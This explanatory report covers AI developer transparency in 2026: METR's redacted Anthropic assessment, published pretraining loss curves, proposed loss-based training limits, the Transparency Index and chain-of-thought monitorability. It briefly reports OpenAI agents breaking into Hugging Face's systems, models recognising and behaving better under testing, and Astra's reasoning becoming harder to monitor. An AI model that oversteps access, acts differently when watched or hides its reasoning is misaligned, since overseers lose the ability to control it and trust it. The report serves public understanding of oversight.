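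Unlike a black bar, a carefully chosen phrase doesn't show readers that something is missing. When the August report came out, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much Anthropic had volunteered, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's agreement that the risk was low suggests that this assumption was broadly right, but it took someone with both versions to notice how much the wording had left out. California's SB 53 requires companies to describe their redactions in the documents it covers, but choosing a vaguer sentence for the public may not count as a redaction.

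### Between publishing and withholding

A company that doesn't want to publish training details can still show them confidentially to an expert, who can tell the public what they imply without revealing them to rivals. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to consult outside advisers about what to publish. METR had no such role at Anthropic, which alone decided whether each redaction was justified.

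METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data "unprecedented". It has a stake in saying so, but it has also worked with four of Anthropic's main rivals and can compare. The access made public some information that no system card would have included, such as METR's finding that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a heavily redacted report to none. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

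METR also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If they can see the evidence, they can form their own view and tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

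The November assessment fell well short of this. A trustworthy reviewer's word would have been nearly enough if the removed evidence had been clear, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not fully agree on the main estimate. Other experts might have read the same figures differently.

METR also depends on Anthropic for future access, and noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Because METR disclosed both facts, readers can take them into account, but they have no way to check whether either influenced how METR interpreted evidence they can't see.

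Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. That study examined whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, and a company can describe how it monitors its agents without revealing how it trains its models. The November study examined how quickly the training itself was improving, so the best evidence about the risk was also some of Anthropic's most valuable commercial information. Confidential access works least well for this kind of question, because an evaluator can hardly explain its answer without revealing something a rival would want.

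In response, Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full report, along with whatever else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company, which would then have to hand over the documents.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the unredacted report on November 27. White refused on December 4, accepting that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and calling this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

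Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said it didn't rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence. Neither of Anthropic's reasons applies strongly to such a request, because a parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, and sharing the report with it could help rivals move faster or take Anthropic's customers only if the report leaked. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

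## Why OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves

On November 22, 2026, seventeen days after METR released its redacted assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its figures on December 4, the same day it refused to show a British parliamentary committee the full METR report. Both companies had kept these numbers private for years, and no law required them to publish them.

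### What a rival can learn from a loss figure

Pretraining loss depends on almost everything that a system card leaves out. Cleaner data, a better architecture, a better training algorithm, a larger model and more compute all lower it. 机器之心 describes the loss curve as one of the secrets that leading developers guarded most closely, because it shows how good a company's data, architecture and algorithms are in combination.

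A model's loss is most useful to a rival who also knows the training compute. If two companies train with the same compute and test their models on the same text, the one with the lower loss must have better methods. Because loss falls smoothly as compute increases, the other company can estimate how much more compute it would need to match that loss. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI showed the shape of such a curve but left out the compute and the fitted values.

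A series of loss figures also shows whether a company's pretraining has stalled. Test scores can hide this, because reinforcement learning raises them too.

### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented loss figures for 13 models in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, and from GPT-3.5 onwards has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. Private code makes a better test than public text, which a model may have memorised.

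| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training, including the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

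Pachocki connects particular losses with particular abilities. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2), but says he doesn't know what they will be. Nobody has a theory that links a given loss to a given ability, so this forecast rests on the recent trend.

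### The stated reasons and the proposed limit

Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration" because it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the urgency of establishing shared safety measures across the industry outweighed that concern.

He has in mind a set of common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects that method to work less well as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

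Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it can still improve, whereas models already score near the maximum on many benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue goals or act on a computer.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named. Loss is hard to compare between companies. It doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model can do, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some part of any text is unpredictable. The constant c in the GPT-4 report's equation represents that part.

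### METR's analysis of the acceleration

Two days after OpenAI's release, METR published an analysis by Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI in a dispute over its research. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR left the unreleased model out of this calculation. According to 机器之心, METR considered a speed-up of 4 to 10 times plausible.

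If the new rate continued, OpenAI's unreleased model would reach a loss of 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, in about two and a half months. At the old rate, it would take almost a year and a half.

An acceleration this large could mean that AI has begun to speed up OpenAI's research, but there are more ordinary explanations. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) criticised METR in *gw's Shortform* for leaving one out. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied the research accumulated over that period all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had publicly described a model from that month in similar terms. The next large training run would then have had five or six months, which is long enough according to outside estimates.

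Anthropic's figures, published ten days after METR's analysis, give some support to gw. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. Between April and November, its released models improved by about 0.022 a year, or 0.043 counting the latest unreleased model. The comparison is rough because it uses only the first and last points. But if AI assistance alone had made OpenAI's loss fall seven times faster, one would expect Anthropic's rate of improvement to have more than doubled, since its staff also use AI heavily.

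Part of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would have been about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. That would make the period after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

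Improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much as improvement in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's December 5 research note that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model that makes good use of long reasoning scores higher on capability tests, while a loss test measures only its immediate prediction of the next token. METR said the note had gone through less review than its usual reports.

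METR also discussed what additional data would help. The programmer and author Sebastian Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), wanted the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would help test gw's account by showing how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

### Anthropic's curve and its unreleased models

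Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called OpenAI's release valuable and said he was "responding in kind". His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), gives losses for Claude models since 2023. The loss fell after Claude 1, to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

Kaplan also included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The August model's loss nearly matched that of Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had pretraining of that quality before its customers did. Kaplan confirmed that the November model was the strongest in use inside the company. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. System cards for released models give little idea of how far ahead a company's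 internal models are.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's main objection to a limit based on loss is that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. He used OpenAI's own figures to show this, alongside scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
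| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are equally good at predicting OpenAI's code, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. o3 gains another 6.5 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts the code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

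Anthropic's models also became more capable while their loss stayed about the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, and their capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress could continue under a cap on loss. In open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as frontier capability (between 35% and 75% as fast, allowing for statistical error). If that also holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it does, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

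Kaplan thought they would do just that, and that it could be more dangerous because more intensive reinforcement learning amplifies any bad habits a model picks up from badly scored tasks. He reported that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. He also acknowledged OpenAI's opposite worry, that a model with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

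Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model, including its general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the company's research AI was doing. As Ben Lorica wrote in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), AI's role in research and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

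### Why the two scales don't match

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their models on their own code, and some code is much more repetitive than other code. OpenAI's 0.761 and Anthropic's 0.237 therefore don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

The companies also cut text into tokens differently. If a model's losses over a file add up to 80, the average loss is 0.8 when the tokenizer cuts the file into 100 tokens and 0.5 when it cuts it into 160, although the model has predicted the file equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, but not for the difference in code. OpenAI's figure is 3.2 times Anthropic's, and Anthropic's tokenizer is unlikely to produce 3.2 times as many tokens, so the choice of test code probably explains much of the gap.

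Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models. Until somebody does, outsiders can follow each company's progress over time but can't rank the two companies by loss.

This makes the figures less risky to publish. A rival can't place its own models on OpenAI's scale without OpenAI's code, and neither company has released its test set. Neither appears to have published parameter counts, token counts, data mixtures or the compute behind each point, although Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Rivals learned when each company's pretraining improved and that both have something stronger in reserve, but not how to achieve the same results.

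### A limit that companies would measure themselves

A developer could deliberately make its model look worse to stay under a limit based on loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test.

Smaller distortions would be harder to spot. If a company trained its model to give 1% of the test tokens a probability of one in a million, each of those tokens would have a loss of 13.8, and the average would rise by about 0.13. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would then appear to be 0.89, close to GPT-4o's. The company could restore the model's normal predictions for those tokens later in training.

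Kaplan pointed out that a company might distort its loss figure without meaning to cheat, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or by training for something other than the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could make it worse with almost no harm to its business. But making a finished model score worse on capability tests would either damage the product or require the company to lie about the results.

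Somebody would therefore have to check, but The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's essay doesn't provide for outside checks, so each company would score itself on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues say competent auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets. The GPT-4 report withheld those details, so enforcing a limit on one published number would require companies to show them to someone in confidence. Kaplan's proposal goes further than Pachocki's by relying on outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to that of its staff. Both companies have promised to accept this arrangement.

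Even with honest measurement, a company could keep finding better training methods under the limit. If the limit ended, or if someone stole the methods, capabilities would jump. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and other companies could improve on the standard later. Zach Stein-Perlman replied on LessWrong that he preferred limits on the compute companies use for research.

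### Safety as a reason to publish

In 2023 OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold details about GPT-4. Pachocki's essay still counts competition as a reason to do so, but it treats safety as the reason to publish. The 2023 safety argument assumed that rivals would use what they learned to go faster, whereas Pachocki assumes they might use it to agree on when to slow down, which they can't do if each company keeps its progress secret.

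Both arguments can be right about the same figure. Other developers can see from OpenAI's chart that pretraining is producing gains again after a long flat period, which may well lead some of them to spend more on it. The harm Pachocki mentions is to OpenAI's own competitive position. Whether publication makes AI safer overall depends on whether the companies agree to anything, and so far they have only exchanged posts about how to measure it.

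The timing also has less generous explanations. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic had come out barely two weeks earlier, and OpenAI looked better by comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

The company that proposes a measure can also shape the rules. Davidmanheim argued in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that because Anthropic uses more tokens per word, an unadjusted comparison of loss per token would make its models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff quickly replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording allowed an adjustment, but thought a company acting in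 good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why they needed one.

Reputation is a weak explanation for why OpenAI published the whole chart, because the flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 is embarrassing. OpenAI could have started the chart at GPT-5.2 and shown only the improvement. It also said on November 30 that it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. The pause would be better evidence of a safety motive than the chart, but OpenAI's statement didn't name anyone outside the company who could verify it.

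Anthropic had its own commercial reason to reply, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors could learn from Kaplan's post that a much stronger model was already running inside the company. However, the capability measures he prefers would probably restrict Anthropic before OpenAI, since Anthropic's best internal model scored about ten points above GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's own index. OpenAI's unreleased model has no published score on that index. Anthropic also announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

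Anthropic may have published figures that it had removed from METR's report a month earlier. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the full report contained the equivalent loss figures, though he had no inside information. METR did list measures of pretraining among the data it saw. If Calvin is right, the competitive reason for secrecy became much weaker within weeks, and the main change in that time was that a rival had published first.

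Google does not appear to have published a comparable curve, though Mowshowitz had called on it to do so in November and others repeated the request after Kaplan's post. Meta and xAI do not appear to have published one for their closed models either. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can measure its loss on a text of their choice without the developer's permission, as Ivanov did.

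## What outside researchers lose

The loss figures of late 2026 gave outsiders a new way to follow progress at OpenAI and Anthropic, but developers still withhold most of what they withheld before. The most systematic record of what they leave out is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT grade AI companies on what they disclose. Stanford's low marks for GPT-4's training data came from an earlier edition of the index.

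### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators in three groups, with one point for each indicator a company satisfies. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, including 20 on data and nine on compute. Thirty concern the model itself, such as its size, test results and risks. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Notes on each indicator explain what counts as disclosure. For licensed data, for example, a company has to name its five largest sources.

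For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to each fill in a report, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they compiled the reports themselves from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
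| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, and public documents for six |

IBM scored 95 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest score in any edition, and earned six of those points for disclosures that no other company made. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Among the inputs to a model, companies disclosed least about training data and training compute. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing on the four indicators for basic information about the model, though they may still have disclosed some of it. One of those indicators covers size, architecture and the kinds of input and output together, so a company that describes everything except the size may not earn the point.

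The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several stricter, so a disclosure that earned a point in 2024 might not earn one in 2025. They also scored four companies for the first time (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, xAI and Midjourney 14 each). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

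The rise in 2024 came after the researchers asked the companies directly for information on the same 100 indicators, instead of searching for public information as they had in 2023. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several gave their training compute and hardware for the first time. So at least some of the information had been missing because nobody had asked for it or nobody at the company had the job of answering, rather than because the company had decided to withhold it. In 2025 only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to send a report, down from 74%.

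The researchers published the 2025 edition on December 9 of that year, and a 2026 edition does not appear to have come out yet.

A total score is a poor guide to how much a researcher can learn about training, because every indicator counts equally. DeepSeek scored only 32 for R1, even though the R1 report explains the training method in detail, because it lost points on data and on topics such as usage statistics. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, especially on data and compute, probably because business customers ask for documentation before they buy.

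### Results that others can't reproduce

To check a published test score, a researcher needs the model, the exact prompts and the code that grades the answers. Wan and colleagues found that companies often test their models extensively but don't disclose enough for anyone else to repeat the tests.

Omitting training details makes it harder for outside researchers to check a company's explanation for a better score. If the company credits a new training method, they can confirm this only by training one model with the method and another without it, which requires the recipe. Researchers could not test OpenAI's claims about reinforcement learning in o1 this way for four months, until DeepSeek and Moonshot published methods they could try.

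Researchers who study a closed model also depend on its owner to keep it available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had used. After complaints, it kept the model open to researchers. If OpenAI had published the full training details, universities could in principle have trained a substitute, though few could have afforded to.

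### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a test question may have memorized the answer. OpenAI estimated how much this affected GPT-3's results, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they assessed adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models show how much missing training details can mislead researchers, even those who have the weights. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning using random rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, yet the model's score on MATH-500, a standard problem set, rose by about 21 percentage points, which was most of the gain that correct rewards produced. The same procedure usually failed on Meta's Llama models and on OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for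 AI (Ai2).

One explanation, from a group led by Fudan University, was that reinforcement learning may have helped Qwen recall test questions, many of which it had evidently already seen. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word in more than half of cases, but it couldn't complete any from a newer set published after its release. Shao's group instead proposed that random rewards strengthened a useful habit Qwen already had of reasoning in code. Neither group could check the training data because Alibaba hadn't published it. By then, many papers had reported new reinforcement learning methods based on results with Qwen alone.

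Outsiders who can't check whether a model was trained on a test's questions can write new ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems in the style of the public test GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading closed models scored about the same on both sets, which is reassuring about those models. But new questions take a lot of work to write, and they stop being new once they reach the web and a developer crawls it again.

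### Energy use

Outside researchers can't work out how much of the electricity American data centres used in 2023 went into training AI models, because the companies don't publish the figures. *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) puts the data centres' total at 176 terawatt-hours, enough for 16.3 million homes, but that covers every kind of computing.

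AI21's short-lived disclosure shows how easily outside researchers could estimate training energy from compute. The company used 6 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours to train its model. At the same efficiency, training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take 167 times as much energy, or 95 to 127 million kilowatt-hours, about what 10,000 American homes use in a year. The real figure would be lower because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. Sam McCandlish put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, so by this estimate training each of them used less energy than that. The estimate excludes experiments and the energy used to run the model for customers after training.

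Carbon emissions are harder to estimate than electricity use. AI21 estimated its emissions at 2 to 300 tonnes, a far wider range than its estimate of energy use, probably because emissions depend heavily on how the electricity is generated and counted.

When developers don't publish figures, poor estimates can circulate for years. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces several myths about AI's environmental impact through newspapers and scientific papers. A well-known 2019 estimate put the emissions from developing one Google language model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. Two years later, Google's researchers wrote that the true figure was about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The outside researchers had assumed less efficient chips and a much larger search for a model design than Google used. The secrecy hurt Google too, because its model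 appeared to have caused far more emissions than it had.

Companies have recently become more willing to discuss how much energy it takes to use a model. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, a figure that excludes training.

### More chips or better methods

Suppose two companies each make as much progress in a year as they would have made by using ten times the compute with their old methods. The first used five times as much compute and doubled its efficiency, while the second doubled its compute and became five times as efficient. Their test scores look the same. If a chip shortage then limits both to 1.2 times as much compute the next year, and each company's efficiency keeps improving as fast as before, the first company's progress falls to a factor of 2.4 and the second's only to 6.

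In December 2026, Ritchie argued that developers should publish training compute mainly because it would help outsiders tell whether progress comes mostly from compute or from better methods. The time needed to build chip factories, data centres and power lines will limit progress if it comes mostly from compute, but there are far fewer limits if it comes mostly from better methods. Epoch AI had asked developers for the same figures some years earlier in *Please Report Your Compute*, for much the same reason. Outside estimates are often too rough to settle the question, and for most recent leading models there are none. Ritchie pointed out that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both recently called for openness with the public, and that their companies could release these figures within a day.

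Kevin Lacker, a reader, rightly objected below the article that companies would count operations in different ways. But the European Commission's guidelines already define what to count, and the error they allow is tiny compared with the uncertainty in outside estimates. More seriously, a total for the final training run leaves out experiments, which Jared Kaplan says use a great deal of Anthropic's compute. The transparency index has separate indicators for the final run and for experiments.

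Three days before Ritchie's article, McCandlish gave an upper limit for most of one company's models in one year. Forecasters would also need to know how each model's total compares with the previous model's.

### Less visible reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. The chain of thought is an incomplete record of the model's computation, but investigators have found it valuable. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who led one of the outside investigations, said the investigation would have been "greatly undermined" without the chains of thought, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*.

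On September 1, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that an anonymous source called the technique *recurrent depth*. It is also known as a *looped transformer*. An ordinary transformer passes text through its layers once for each token. A looped transformer passes it through some of those layers again, so it can do more computation before producing each token.

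The design was already public. About two months earlier, Raschka had described a small open model that uses it, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice to get the depth of a 44-layer model without extra parameters. Because the model uses the same parameters twice per token, an outsider who applied the 6ND rule without knowing about the looping would estimate about half the true compute.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called the report confused but didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. The only figure he gave was that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and he promised more about the architecture later. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the figure into a number of layers without relying on leaks. *How concerned should we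 be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an outside analysis, estimates that Astra has three or four loops, but this is a guess based on Pachocki's remark.

OpenAI was more open about the effect. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, lists among the most important facts about the launch that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. According to the system card, OpenAI measured this by having a second model read Astra's chain of thought and try to work out what Astra had done in a task. The second model succeeded less often than with GPT‑5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. OpenAI also wrote that it wouldn't accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but didn't give the limit.

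Neither document names recurrent depth as a cause. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said the decline came from the model's greater intelligence, not from changes to its architecture. That may be true, since a more capable model needs fewer written steps for the same problem, but extra loops would also let a model write less. Separating the two causes would require comparing Astra with a similar model that doesn't loop, which only OpenAI could do. On September 9, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour. OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised details since.

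Developers could agree to limit looping if it is what shortens the reasoning, but if intelligence alone does so, every developer will face the problem whatever design it chooses. Several of the experts interviewed for *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. That worry could justify some secrecy, because a full account of how OpenAI made looping work would help others copy it. But it hardly applies to the number of loops, since an open model's loop count was already public.

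Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a disclosure that would reveal less than a model's full design. It defines a measure, based on work at Google DeepMind, of how many steps of computation a model can do in sequence without writing any of them down. A company could publish that number for each model so that outsiders could see whether it was rising.

European officials may already know more than the public. In a 2025 paper, Pachocki and co-authors asked developers to evaluate how well their models could be monitored and report the results. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the AI Office.

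### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, eight months after the original report. R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review at a journal, and eight referees read the paper.

Peer reviewers asked for details that DeepSeek had left out of its R1 paper, and the new version includes many of them. DeepSeek disclosed that it had used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, first for about 198 hours to train an experimental model called R1-Zero, then for about 80 hours to train the final R1. Including the preparation of training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 5.5% of the chip-hours DeepSeek had reported for pretraining V3, the model on which R1 is built. Forecasters could therefore see that DeepSeek had greatly improved reasoning for little money, and that companies had a lot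 of room to spend more on the same method.

DeepSeek described its reinforcement learning data by type and quantity, added safety tests, and toned down passages that described the model in human terms. It explained how it had searched the pretraining data for contamination, meaning text that overlapped with its test questions, and wrote that it had removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this method misses paraphrased questions.

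The referees raised a suspicion OpenAI had voiced in January that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train V3 probably included text written by AI. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but found the denial plausible because other laboratories had since got good results using the published method without such copying. Those results are better evidence than DeepSeek's denial, and the laboratories could get them only because DeepSeek had published the method.

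Peer review didn't make R1 fully reproducible. DeepSeek released only samples of its training data, and a referee can't verify a chip-hour figure. The review was also slow. By September, DeepSeek had already updated R1 and released a successor to V3, so a company worried about rivals would have lost little by answering the referees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have put any of their leading models through a similar review.

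### Models with a complete record

Very few developers release everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data description required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. One exception outside that group is Olmo 3, which Ai2 released with its weights, training text, code, and copies of the model saved throughout training. Ai2 also reported that training the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 chips and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

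Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for a test question instead of trying to infer from the model's answers whether the question was there. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace takes a model's answer and finds passages in the training data that match it word for word, usually within seconds. If the answer contains a false statement, a user can check whether the model repeated it from a web page or produced the error itself. Copies of the model saved during training let researchers see when an ability appeared and resume training from that point with different data.

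A finding about Olmo may not apply to Astra or Claude. Training with random rewards raised Qwen's scores and did little for OLMo 2's, although both are transformers of similar size trained largely on web text. Olmo 3 is also far less capable than the leading closed models, so researchers can't use it to learn how monitorability changes at Astra's level of capability. Fully documented models are very good for learning how training works in general, but they can't replace information about the models that hundreds of millions of people use.

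### Testing behaviour without the recipe

A developer could reply that omitting training details matters little to the public, because people can test a model's behaviour without knowing how it was trained, just as they can measure a car's fuel consumption without knowing how its engine was made.

Outside researchers can answer many questions by testing a model, without knowing how it was built. A hospital that wants to know whether a model summarises its records accurately should try it on those records, and knowing the number of layers wouldn't help. Testing can also show how often a model refuses harmful requests, how it treats different dialects, and what it costs per task. It can even reveal memorised answers, as Scale AI showed with new mathematics problems.

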